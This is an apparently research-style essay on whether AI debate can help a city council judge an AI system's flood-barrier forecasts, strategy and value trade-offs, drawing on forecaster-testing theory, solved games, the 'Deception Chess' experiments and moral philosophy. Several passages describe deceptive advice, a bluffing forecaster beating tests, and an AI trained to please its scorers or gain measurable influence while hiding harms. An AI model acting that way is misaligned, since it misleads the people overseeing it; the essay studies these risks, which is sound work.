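Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5%. Anyone who disagrees can say which number they would change, so the format suits debate well. But the result is sensitive to small changes. If the first five probabilities were each ten points higher and the last were 100%, the answer would be nearly 13%. A judge would find it very hard to tell whether the third claim deserves 40% or 50%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

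Yudkowsky objects to this way of estimating in general and calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that almost anything looks unlikely if someone lists enough steps and gives each a modest-sounding probability. With six steps at 80% each, the combined probability is 26%.

His example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but Silver later wrote that the estimate hadn't come from a statistical model.

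Yudkowsky thinks people often make two mistakes. When they judge a later stage, they forget to assume that the earlier ones have already happened. For example, a candidate who has survived three stages is stronger than people thought at the start, so the next stage should look easier. People also overlook ways to reach the outcome that skip a stage.

The same method can also be used in the other direction. Nate Soares of MIRI, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, argues that many things would have to go right for humanity to avoid disaster. If there are six of them at 80% each, the chance of safety is only 26%. One list makes disaster look unlikely and another makes safety look unlikely, though the arithmetic is correct in both cases. Much of the result therefore depends on the choice of what to list, which is made before a judge examines any of the numbers.

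Splitting a forecast into stages still helps when people know the parts better than the whole, as with road accidents and wheat, but it is doubtful that anyone does here. A careful forecaster can at least make both lists, one for disaster and one for safety, and check that the two chances add up to 100%. In these examples they add up to 52%, so at least one is too low.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

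If the council can't tell from the arguments whom to trust, it may use records of past forecasts instead. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

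Forecasters are *calibrated* if the events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. A calibrated forecaster can still know very little. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

It is surprisingly hard to design a test that nobody can pass by bluffing. *Expressible inspections* (Hu and Shmaya, 2013) gives an example. Each day a forecaster states the probability of some event. They get a penalty point if they were on the wrong side of 50% and a credit if they were on the right side. They fail if, after many days, the penalties exceed the credits by more than a small fraction of the number of days. Someone who knows the true probabilities will almost certainly pass.

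Someone who knows nothing can do this too, by only ever saying 25% or 75%. This forecaster keeps two tallies. R₀ is how many more times their 75% forecasts have been wrong than right, and R₁ is the same for their 25% forecasts. A tally counts as zero if those forecasts have been right more often than wrong. Each day the forecaster says 25% with probability R₀ / (R₀ + R₁), and otherwise says 75%. If R₀ is zero, they say 75%.

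Suppose the tallies R₀ and R₁ are 6 and 2, so the forecaster says 25% with probability 3/4. The squares of the tallies sum to 36 + 4 = 40.

- If the event happens, there is a 3/4 chance that R₁ rises to 3 and a 1/4 chance that R₀ falls to 5. The sum of squares becomes 45 or 29, which averages 41.
- If it doesn't happen, there is a 3/4 chance that R₁ falls to 1 and a 1/4 chance that R₀ rises to 7. The sum becomes 37 or 53, which also averages 41.

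Whatever happens, the sum grows by at most 1 a day on average. After 10,000 days its average is at most 10,000, so the penalties exceed the credits by at most about 141 on average, or 1.4% of the days. This forecaster will nearly always pass a test that allows an excess of 5%, despite having learned nothing about the events.

The economists Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2008 that uninformed forecasters can pass a very general class of tests, and Shmaya obtained a related result the same year. As Hu and Shmaya state it, if an informed forecaster passes a test with probability 1 − ε, then an uninformed one has a strategy that passes with probability arbitrarily close to 1 − ε, whatever happens. This applies when any rejection must come after a finite time and the only forecasts the test uses are those made as events unfolded.

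Tests can work if those conditions change. For example, a tester can ask the forecaster to state in advance what they would forecast after every possible sequence of events, including those that never occur. In the most general setting, where a test may also run forever before producing a result, some tests pass informed forecasters and reject bluffers.

Another approach is to limit what the bluffer can compute. Hu and Shmaya construct a test that no computer program, and therefore no AI system, can beat in every possible world. But this guarantees only that a bluffing program would fail in some possible world, which may not be the one the council is in.

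It also helps to compare forecasters on the same questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions were about whether the sun will rise. The Metaculus score makes this comparison, and on average it is higher for whoever is closer to the true probabilities. A bot that switched between 25% and 75% according to its past errors would score far below professionals who knew something about the questions.

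A user may not need to know which experts are informed. Olszewski and Peski, in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, consider someone who repeatedly makes the same kind of decision and has a default choice when there is no advice. They propose a contract with a trial period, after which the user permanently dismisses the expert if decisions based on the forecasts have turned out worse on average than the default would have, counting the expert's pay. Otherwise the expert keeps the job and gets a small share of the benefit. In the long run, the user loses almost nothing by hiring an ignorant expert and gets nearly the full value of an informed one.

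This method works best when the decisions never stop and the user values later results as much as early ones. A user who values later results less can't always do as well. The method could suit a city that opens and closes its flood gates on an AI system's advice, since it would make that decision many times a year. It doesn't suit the decision to build the flood barrier, because the council would have spent the money before it had grounds to dismiss the system.

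### Forecasts that have to fit together

A council that can't wait for the outcome can still check whether a system's forecasts contradict each other. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. For example, if a system gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one of those forecasts must be wrong.

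The researchers measure how bad a contradiction is by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose the AI system gives a 55% chance that the sea will rise at least 30 centimetres by 2075, and a 60% chance that it will rise at least 50. A trader pays the system $55 for a ticket that pays $100 if the sea rises at least 30 centimetres, and sells it a similar ticket for 50 centimetres for $60. The trader is $5 up and can't lose that money, because if the sea rises enough for the trader to owe $100 on the second ticket, the first ticket pays the trader $100 too. If the sea rises by 40 centimetres, only the first ticket pays, and the trader makes $105.

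Paleka and colleagues generated many sets of related questions and put them to language models. Models that contradicted themselves less also tended to be more accurate on questions whose outcomes were known. Consistency is therefore some evidence of skill, but this is only a correlation across the forecasters they tested, on questions that were settled fairly soon.

The council could ask the AI system hundreds of related questions, in separate conversations so that it couldn't repeat its earlier answers, and check whether the answers are consistent. For example, the chance that the port moves by 2075 can't be lower than the chance that it moves by 2050. If the system estimates the chance of a serious flood directly, and again by multiplying the chances of each stage given the stages before it, the two answers should be close. The councillors can do these checks without knowing about the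 sea or trusting the system.

But a system could pass every consistency check and still be wrong, for example by expecting the sea to fall by a metre. Training a system to pass the checks would also make passing them weaker evidence of accuracy, because the system could learn to make its answers agree without learning anything more about the sea. A failed check is more informative. If the answers for 30 and 50 centimetres conflict, the council knows that at least one is wrong, but it has to go back to the tide records and climate models to work out which.

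## Can a long-range strategy be justified before it is tried?

Planning the barrier requires strategy as well as forecasting, because developers, residents and future councils will respond to it. Players in board games also respond to each other, but under fixed rules, and computers have solved some of these games. We can use the solved games to see how long a justification for a strategy has to be, at least in a very simple setting.

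### How long a proof a game needs

A forced checkmate in two moves is easy to justify. White names a move, Black has perhaps thirty legal replies, and White needs one mating answer to each. A beginner can check all thirty. Each extra move multiplies the number of lines by thirty, so a mate in six could require checking about 24 million. A quiet move that improves a knight's prospects for the rest of the game is even harder to justify, because the player who recommends it usually can't prove that it's good. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) notes that for most chess positions, finding the true result is hopelessly beyond both people and chess programs.

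Checkers is an extreme case. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. The project began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at its peak. They worked backwards from the end of the game to compute the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They also worked forwards from the start until every line they needed reached one of those positions, which took roughly 10¹⁴ steps.

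The whole proof would have filled many tens of terabytes, so the stored proof contains only the top of it, about ten million positions. A program recomputes the rest of any line in about two minutes. Doing this for all ten million would have taken one computer of that time 38 years. Every step can be checked, because it is either a legal move or a known result, but no person could find a flaw by reading the proof.

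A debate about checkers could still be short, because the debaters could play a game instead of presenting the proof. If Alice says checkers is a draw and Bob says he can win, the judge watches them play once. The result is informative only if both play almost perfectly, which requires enormous computing power.

The number of positions doesn't determine how long a proof has to be. Gardner's minichess, played on a 5×5 board, has about 9 × 10¹⁸ legal positions, comparable to checkers. In *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved*, Mhalla and Prost (2013) proved it a draw with a set of moves that a person can check. The pawns quickly block each other, so many lines end with one side shuffling its king between two squares while the other can't break through. A chess player can see this without searching further, although Mhalla and Prost used a chess program to handle the obviously bad moves.

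Sometimes a long-range strategy is a single rule that can be justified before it is tried. In ordinary Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six high, and four in a row wins. *Misère Connect Four is Solved* (Steele and Larremore, 2025) studies the reverse game, in which four in a row loses. The second player wins by always dropping a disc on top of the first player's last one. The first player's discs then land only in odd-numbered rows and the second player's only in even-numbered rows, so neither can make a vertical or diagonal four. The first player must eventually complete a four along the bottom row, by the 37th move at the latest.

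By contrast, a table of results for ordinary Connect Four on the same board takes 89.6 gigabytes, as Böck (2025) found in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*. This comparison slightly favors the rule, since the table covers every possible position, while the rule covers only games in which the second player has followed it from the start. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, found that a similar limit, covering only the Connect Four positions that can arise when at least one player never errs, required 9,074 times fewer positions than covering them all. This is encouraging for the council, which needs a plan that copes with whatever others do, but doesn't need the best response to every bad situation it could have created for itself.

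A short proof can also show that a winning strategy exists without showing what it is. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) gives an argument by the mathematician John Nash that the first player can always win. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and use that strategy. An extra stone never hurts, so both players would win, which is impossible. Since Hex can't end in a draw, the first player must have a winning strategy. The argument is easy to follow, but it doesn't identify any good moves. A council could likewise be certain that some plan would protect the city without knowing which one.

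In general, there is probably no short proof that a chess strategy is perfect. *On numbers and endgames* cites a 1981 result by Fraenkel and Lichtenstein that computing a perfect strategy on an n × n board takes time exponential in n. The result concerns ever larger boards, so particular positions on an ordinary board can still have short proofs.

### A weak player with three advisers

In 2023, members of the forum LessWrong tested whether a weak chess player could benefit from the advice of stronger players who might be lying. In *Deception Chess*, the player faces a computer and consults three advisers. One wants the player to win and the other two want the player to lose, but all three claim to be helping.

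In the first game, the player, Alex, was rated roughly 800 to 900, the advisers about 1500 to 1600, and the computer perhaps 1200 to 1300. Alex won, although a player rated 400 points below the opponent should score about 9% without help.

Alex also picked the wrong adviser as the honest one, with 70% confidence. At move 21 the honest adviser recommended an active square for the queen. One of the liars privately agreed that this was the best move, so he made up a worry that the queen might get trapped there, and Alex believed him. A chess program later showed that the queen really could have been trapped. Near the end, the honest adviser suggested a sacrifice that he thought would lead to a simple win, but it looked so suspicious that nobody else supported it.

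Alex concentrated on whether each move was good rather than on who was honest, and he avoided anything risky. He said that comparing the suggested moves was much easier than finding good ones himself, and debate relies on this difference. But the liar he trusted had been giving good advice on purpose, planning to betray him later, and the computer collapsed before the liar got the chance.

In the second game the player, Max, was new to chess, and his advisers had ratings of about 1900 on Chess.com. On move 22 a lying adviser told him to take a rook. The honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder. Max was running out of time and took the rook. The computer took his queen on the next move, and he went on to lose. The argument against his move was about as short as a chess argument can be, but it didn't help him because three people were advising him and he had no time to check what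 they said.

Afterwards, Max correctly identified one of the liars and was sure of it. Once he learned that there were two, he named the other with 90% confidence. So Max lost even though he had judged his advisers fairly well, while the winner had misjudged his.

The organiser ran only these two games. One win in two is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Max also had trouble with chess notation, which the organiser considered a flaw in the experiment. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people advised by far more capable AI systems will also be confused about basic things.

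A few moves can greatly change a chess player's results. In *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026), taking one well-chosen move per game from a strong program raised a player's average score from 0.51 to 0.67, and taking four raised it to 0.91. The study didn't test harmful advice, but a dishonest adviser could presumably do comparable damage with a few well-chosen bad moves while giving good advice the rest of the time.

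Richard Willis tried a version with written arguments in *AI debate*, also on LessWrong. Two imaginary AI advisers, one of them deceptive, argued for different moves in the same position. Three readers who explained their choice, including one rated 2100, all picked the weaker move, though the difference was small. One of them sided with the honest adviser at first, but switched after that adviser defended its move with a line too long for the reader to follow.

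In another position, readers could question the advisers. The same reader asked several questions, decided with 75% confidence to trust the deceptive adviser, and turned an advantage of about two pawns into a deficit of about two. The reader couldn't see why the move was losing even with a chess program's analysis six moves ahead. The advisers in this position couldn't answer each other, so a proper debate might have gone better. Willis doubted it, because there were too many possible continuations for concrete lines to settle the argument, and he thought both sides could appeal to general principles equally well.

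Commenters on the original games suggested having the advisers play the position out against each other and then copying the winner's moves. A liar could then win only by finding good moves. The organiser ruled this out because the games were meant to represent decisions about advanced AI, which nobody can rehearse.

### Knowing whether a position is good

Outside games, people often can't tell whether they are in a good position even after they have reached it. In 2020 Paul Christiano argued that an AI system might be able to tell, but that people might have no way to get the answer from it. He calls a fact *accessible* if people can check it, or if a system trained on things they can check also reports it correctly, and *inaccessible* otherwise. For example, people can check a prediction of how senators will vote but not a description of the alliances between the senators, although a system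 may need to represent those alliances to predict the votes.

Suppose developers reward a system for correct answers where they can check them, and for plausible and consistent answers elsewhere. The system might learn to report what it knows, or it might learn to give whatever answer will please the people scoring it. Both habits earn full marks on the checkable questions, but the second may score higher on the rest, because true answers sometimes seem implausible.

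People might hope to avoid long-range questions by having AI systems keep them safe and gather resources and influence for now, then deciding later how to use them. They would then only need to know whether they will be in a better position next year. Christiano thinks that even this is largely inaccessible. Influence includes trust, useful knowledge and secure computers, and a system can make a visible gain by depleting something nobody measures. He imagines a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured numbers. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose patience, and it would struggle to hire anyone.

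Competition makes this worse. An AI system with a goal that is easy to measure could use everything it knows to gain influence, while a system serving people could use only what they can evaluate. A good outcome requires a way to measure how well people are really doing, while a measurable goal of any kind is enough for a bad one.

One commenter suggested measuring a person's resources by how well they could pursue many different goals, on average. Christiano agreed that this would be progress if anyone could measure it. But it depends on how well the person would do at things they will never attempt, so it is inaccessible too.

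The argument is informal, and Christiano said there was a reasonable chance of finding a way around it. The argument also depends on how much important knowledge is of this kind. Christiano considered that people might be able to justify most interesting conclusions by reasoning, but he doubted this would hold in the long term.

Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* accepts the problem and blames the way developers build AI. He imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. People train a system to predict where the planets will be, and it becomes very accurate. Presumably it has found something like the law of gravity, but nobody can read that off its millions of weights. If people reward it for explaining itself, they get explanations that sound right to people who don't know the law. (A commenter objected that the system might not contain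 the law at all, since ancient astronomers made good predictions without it.)

Flint argues that engineers normally design things like aeroplanes and microwave ovens from parts they understand, and can say why each part is there. Machine learning instead searches through a huge number of possible systems for one that scores well. He thinks people need to look inside such systems and rely more on design.

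Christiano replied that in AI, search was far outperforming design, though AI systems might one day do the designing. Another commenter pointed out that even a system designed from scratch would change as it learned. After reading a book, it would know things that nobody had put there. A strategy could change in the same way. The council might understand every part of the plan it approved, but much less of it after the AI system had adjusted it for ten years.

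### Arguing about strategy in organisations

Businesses have used structured disagreement for decades. In *devil's advocacy*, someone criticises a proposed plan without having to offer an alternative. In *dialectical inquiry*, a second group builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides argue. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear.

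Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of business students analyse a company's strategy. Groups that debated two opposing plans, or had some members act as devil's advocates against a single plan, produced better recommendations than groups that simply sought consensus. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and with each other. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) later found that someone who sincerely disagreed stimulated better thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. This is a mild worry for debate, where training may reward a system for opposing an answer even if the system has found nothing wrong with it.

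These results support the modest claim that criticism improves plans. They provide much less evidence about whether anyone can verify a strategy in advance. In a case exercise, raters score the recommendation by reading it, and nobody carries it out and checks the results ten years later. The raters may well have given a high mark to a persuasive plan that would have failed.

### Taking a strategy in steps

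Yudkowsky argues that people can't foresee the effects of a plan that depends on facts they don't know. One reply is that they may not need to, because they can take one small step, look at the result, and turn back if it is bad. A city can sometimes undo a decision this way, unlike a chess player, who can't take back a move.

Suppose the barrier would cost €1 billion, and there is a 20% chance that the ground on the east side can't carry it. Building straight away then has an expected loss of €200 million. If a €30 million test section would reveal the problem within a year, the test is worth building. It would also settle the dispute between the engineer and the AI system without the council having to understand either side's argument.

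Testing a strategy first works when the test quickly measures what the council cares about and the result arrives before the council has committed itself. Strategies often fail to meet at least one of these conditions. A partly built flood barrier may attract new housing to the low land behind it, and the council can't easily move the residents out. Waiting is also risky, because a storm may arrive during the test year.

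Good plans can also look bad halfway through. The honest adviser's sacrifice looked like a trap, and one of AlphaZero's best ideas began with a bishop move that looked wasted. Some chess endings are easy to follow. With a king and rook against a king, White can win by steadily shrinking the rectangle available to the black king, a strategy that *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) applies to 175,168 positions. But the same paper mentions a seven-piece position in which White needs 545 moves to force mate. Someone who checked for progress every fifty moves might give up long before the end.

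Bad plans can look good for just as long. The liar in the first chess game would have passed a check on every move where he was honest, and the hidden harms Christiano describes don't show up in measurable results. A track record of good results may only mean that no step has yet been worth sabotaging.

Yudkowsky's pivotal acts are the hardest case because they are difficult to try on a small scale. A small trial also can't show how a system will behave once it is too powerful to stop. The reply that a strategy can be tried in small steps therefore works best for decisions like the barrier, where people can survive a failure and learn from it.

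Even there, the council should require the system to predict each stage in advance, including the stages where things will seem to be going badly. If it predicts two years of falling port traffic followed by a recovery, the council can check after two years whether traffic is recovering. Without that prediction, the system could explain away any bad result as a sacrifice whose benefits are still to come.

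## Can value judgements be argued step by step?

The council could agree on every forecast and every point of strategy and still disagree about whose homes to protect. Suppose it can afford only one of two lines across the harbour. Everyone agrees that the northern line would shelter the 600 homes of the old fishing quarter, where many families have lived for generations, and that the southern line would shelter 900 newer flats.

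Debate about values requires only that someone can justify a single verdict to a person who doubts it. People often confuse this with being able to state what people value in a compact set of principles. A council with no theory of fairness might still find a good reason to build the northern line, so debate about values doesn't have to fail even if they don't fit into principles.

### Rules that keep needing exceptions

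McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that no set of rules can capture how a good person decides what to do. He uses kindness as his example. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is that someone has a right, even though respecting it will upset someone else. A fully kind person also notices when this is so. McDowell concludes that the virtues are a single ability to see what a situation requires, rather than separate skills.

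He follows Aristotle in thinking that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. However carefully someone drafts a code, there will be cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong even to its author. This can happen without the author changing their mind, because their view never fitted into a formula.

McDowell uses an example from Wittgenstein to answer the natural objection that, without a rule, nothing makes today's verdict consistent with yesterday's. A pupil who is learning to add 2 gets everything right up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, and sees nothing different about these steps. The pupil's earlier answers did not show that the pupil would continue correctly. McDowell thinks that people's confidence in arithmetic, which he isn't trying to undermine, rests on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way, and that ethical judgement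 rests on the same kind of thing.

The comparison with mathematics is less reassuring for a judge in a debate. McDowell acknowledges that mathematics has no hard cases, where people disagree about whether a concept applies and argument can't settle it. People only partly share a sense of what is fair, while nearly everyone agrees on how to add 2.

When arguments about a hard case run out, people say things like "You simply aren't seeing it." McDowell holds that they can be right to think the case has a correct answer even if they have no universal rule, stated or unstated, that gives it. They can still describe the case so that the other person notices what they notice, or explain what the concept is for. Neither forces agreement as a proof does, but he counts both as appeals to reason.

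A debate could include such appeals, but the judge would have trouble checking them. A skilful description of families losing their ancestral homes might help a councillor see something important, or it might make them forget the people in the flats. The opponent can offer a rival description, but the judge has no rule for choosing between the two.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of *moral particularism*, gives principles an even smaller role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible version of the view is that moral thought can be rational without a suitable supply of principles, which are "at best crutches" and may lead people into error. Dancy's main argument is that a fact can be a reason in one case and not in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to the friend, but not if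 you learn that the friend stole it from a library.

*Generalists* think that moral thought does depend on principles. Väyrynen, in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, describes the common view that familiar rules are inexact but close to correct ones. For example, a rule against hurting people has to allow for self-defence. A generalist can change the rule about books to "return what you borrowed to its rightful owner". Particularists expect further exceptions to every revised rule, and it is hard to see how either side could prove whether the list of exceptions ends.

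A debate doesn't need the whole list. If Alice argues that the council should protect as many homes as possible, Bob can point out that the fishing quarter has a care home whose residents couldn't get out in time. He can do this without a general rule for when frailty matters more than numbers, but he has to find the exception, and the judge has to recognise its importance without such a rule.

### When neither option is better

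Even a judge who sees everything relevant may be unable to say which option is better. Chang (2017) argues in *Hard Choices* that this isn't always due to ignorance. Someone might taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and find neither tastier. If the two were equally tasty, adding whipped cream to the pie should make it tastier than the sorbet. But the person may find the pie tastier with cream and still not find it tastier than the sorbet.

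In general, let A+ be a slightly improved version of A.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B. So they aren't equally good.

Philosophers disagree about what this means.

- **Joseph Raz** thinks that the options are incomparable. His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) describes it, is a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Reason rules out the bad options, and the person then simply chooses among the rest. Times Higher Education's *Charity or char*, a review of Raz's work, applies this to someone who can spend a pay rise on charity or on a cleaner.
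- **Ruth Chang** thinks that the options are comparable but *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. When options are on a par, a person can commit to some feature of one, such as the intellectual excitement of a career in philosophy, and so create a reason to choose it.
- **Luke Elson** thinks that "better" is vague in such cases, so it may be indeterminate which option is better. Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, doubts that willing alone can create reasons. A promise to give someone £10 creates a reason, but it does so by changing the facts.

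One option may also be better even though nobody knows which. In that case, more debate might help. On the other three views, there may be no winner to find, and a judge who still has to name one will reward the more persuasive debater, so training will teach the systems to persuade.

Debaters could instead argue that neither line is better, as Alice could with Alaska and Bali. The council, as judge, can use Chang's argument to test this by asking whether sheltering ten more flats would make one line better. If it wouldn't, the lines probably aren't equally good, and a coin toss would be an odd way to choose between them.

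Parity is also a problem for step-by-step argument, because correct comparisons can lead to a bad conclusion. Suppose the council compares three plans: the northern line with a pumping station, the southern line, and the northern line without the station. It judges correctly that the southern line is no worse than the northern line with the station, and that the northern line without the station is no worse than the southern line. A debater could use these judgements to talk the council out of the station, although the northern line is plainly better with it. As Chang points out, "not worse than" doesn't carry over from one pair to the next if options can be on a par.

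Comparing one respect at a time has a similar problem. Chang says that if two careers are on a par in every respect except that one pays more, the better-paid one isn't necessarily better overall. So the council could compare the lines correctly on heritage, disruption and cost, and still not know how they compare overall.

A choice between options on a par can also matter a great deal, whereas choosing wrongly between two plans with nearly the same net benefit does little harm. Choosing the northern line instead of the southern one, for example, would greatly affect the people in the flats.

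Chang holds that individuals can rationally either commit or drift. It is less clear how a council could commit, since its members may commit to different options. *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting* considers a related problem in sharing out health care, and asks why reasons from certain decision processes might rank such options better than independent reasons do. A council could similarly agree on a procedure in advance, such as a vote after a public hearing. The vote would give it a reason to build one line, but wouldn't show that the debaters had overlooked a reason beforehand.

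### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

Debate about values would be pointless if people kept their judgements even when their reasons were refuted. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, proposed that moral judgements mostly come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards.

Haidt's best-known evidence is an unpublished experiment from 2000 with 31 students at the University of Virginia. One story was about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When students condemned this, an interviewer countered their reasons, for instance by saying that nobody had been harmed. The share who thought it was acceptable rose only from 20% to 32%. Many of the others eventually said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Haidt and his colleagues called this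 *moral dumbfounding*. The students also considered a more ordinary dilemma about stealing to save a loved one's life. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the researchers expected them to weigh the arguments calmly in that case.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that people had reasons but that the interview kept them from stating those reasons. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students found it believable that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nothing bad would come of it (20).

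Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students, 21 of whom condemned the act. The interviewer told 19 of the 21 that "no harm has occurred or will occur", and none changed their verdict. Of the 21, 17 withdrew at least one reason, and 15 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 believed the act would have bad consequences. When the interviewer asked 17 students about this inconsistency, all agreed they shouldn't have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured, or thought they had to answer as if no harm were possible.

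Some of the withdrawn reasons were good even if the siblings came to no harm. A person can condemn drunk driving even when nobody was hurt, because somebody could have been. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) similarly argue in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* that people condemn supposedly harmless acts because those acts could have caused harm.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who truly had no reason to support their verdict. Of 53 students, 14 both accepted that the siblings had done no harm and thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had condemned the act. In interviews, one changed her verdict, one changed her mind about harmless acts, one said that he had only been describing the usual norm, and one kept his verdict but couldn't explain it.

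Royzman and colleagues count this as 1 person in 53, a rate they can't distinguish from zero. But 39 of the 53 had a possible reason to object, so their answers can't show what people do when they have no reason. Leaving them out gives a fairer figure of 1 in 14, and with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a third. The study gives good grounds to doubt Haidt's figure, but it can't establish that dumbfounding hardly ever happens.

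*Just wrong?* also disputes that conclusion. It reports dumbfounding in a Chinese sample, an Indian sample and a mixed sample mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, and cites earlier work in which beliefs about harm didn't adequately explain the dumbfounding.

Even if dumbfounding is common for taboos, it may be rarer for public decisions. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests that people struggle to explain why taboo acts are wrong because they almost never discuss them. When incest comes up, people typically call it wrong and change the subject. People often argue about housing and public money, so councillors should have had much more practice at giving reasons for or against the barrier.

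Royzman's interviews suggest a more practical problem for debate. Suppose a debater assures the council that the city will rehouse everyone from the fishing quarter and that nobody will suffer. A councillor who doesn't believe this may drop the objection because repeating it seems stubborn. Anyone reading the record would then conclude that the objection had failed. To guard against this, the council could privately ask each member whether they believe the assurance, as Royzman and colleagues asked their students.

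### What professional judges do

Judges spend their careers giving reasons for contested verdicts. But in *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), the law professors Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski and the federal magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich argue that judges mostly decide by intuition and sometimes override it by deliberating.

A group of 252 trial judges in Florida took a test of three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. The judges solved an average of 1.23 of the three puzzles.

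An earlier experiment by the same researchers was closer to legal work. Judges considered a case in which a barrel had fallen from a warehouse and injured someone. The workers secure one barrel in 1,000 badly. A badly secured barrel has a 90% chance of breaking loose, and a well secured one a 1% chance. Among a million barrels, 900 badly secured ones and 9,990 well secured ones would break loose, so the chance that negligence caused the accident is only about 8%. Around 40% of the judges chose the right range, below 25%, and about as many chose a figure above 75%.

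These problems show that experience in giving reasons doesn't prevent quick mistakes, even when the answer can be checked in a minute. They involve arithmetic and probability, so they don't show how well judges handle values. A debater could have corrected most of the mistakes with a single calculation, but a judge can't calculate how much a neighbourhood's history should count. A judge whose intuition about that is wrong may write a fluent opinion defending it.

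### Agreeing without agreeing why

Courts with several judges can decide cases even when the judges hold very different moral theories. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained this in the 1990s with what he called *incompletely theorised agreements*, in which people agree on a decision and a fairly narrow reason for it while disagreeing about the deeper principles or leaving them unstated. For example, they may agree to protect an endangered species although some care about its usefulness to people and others think it has value of its own.

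If he is right, a debate about values can stop at the first reason that all the decision-makers accept, without reaching the foundations of ethics. One councillor wants to prevent as much suffering as possible, another thinks the city has a duty to people who can't protect themselves, and a third asks what a decent city would do. All three may accept that the council shouldn't leave care home residents in the path of a flood they can't escape. Debate treats human judgement as an oracle, so the councillors don't have to explain why they accept this.

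If the judges stop early, they may agree because they all overlook the same thing, particularly if they come from similar backgrounds. Five councillors who own houses on high ground might agree that homeowners should bear their own flood risk. The narrow reason may also fail in the next case, and without a deeper principle the council may not notice that its two decisions conflict. Sunstein accepted that people sometimes need more general principles, for instance to correct such inconsistencies.

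If the councillors disagree about the decision itself, the debate has no point of agreement at which to stop. Two councillors may hear every argument and still disagree about whether 300 extra homes matter more than the history of the fishing quarter.

### Testing debate about values

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell assume, much as McDowell concludes, that human values are too complex to describe with simple rules. They therefore propose that AI systems learn values by asking people questions. But people's first answers can reflect ignorance or bias, and people may reject them after more thought. Irving and Askell want the answers people would give on reflection, and hope debate can help people reach them.

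Whether value judgements can be argued step by step depends on how people reason, which no theorem about debate can establish. Stronger debaters should improve people's verdicts if hearing the best case on each side makes people more thoughtful, but could make them worse if people mostly respond to vivid stories and to whoever shares their politics. Irving and Askell therefore wanted experiments with people as both debaters and judges, rather than waiting for AI systems that could argue well.

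Most experiments since then have used questions with known answers, such as the physics puzzles of Barnes and her colleagues. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people judged questions about stories that they couldn't read in full. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing from a single expert, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested more political claims, about COVID-19. People judged these more accurately after a debate between AI systems than after advice from one system, though those who began with sceptical views gained less.

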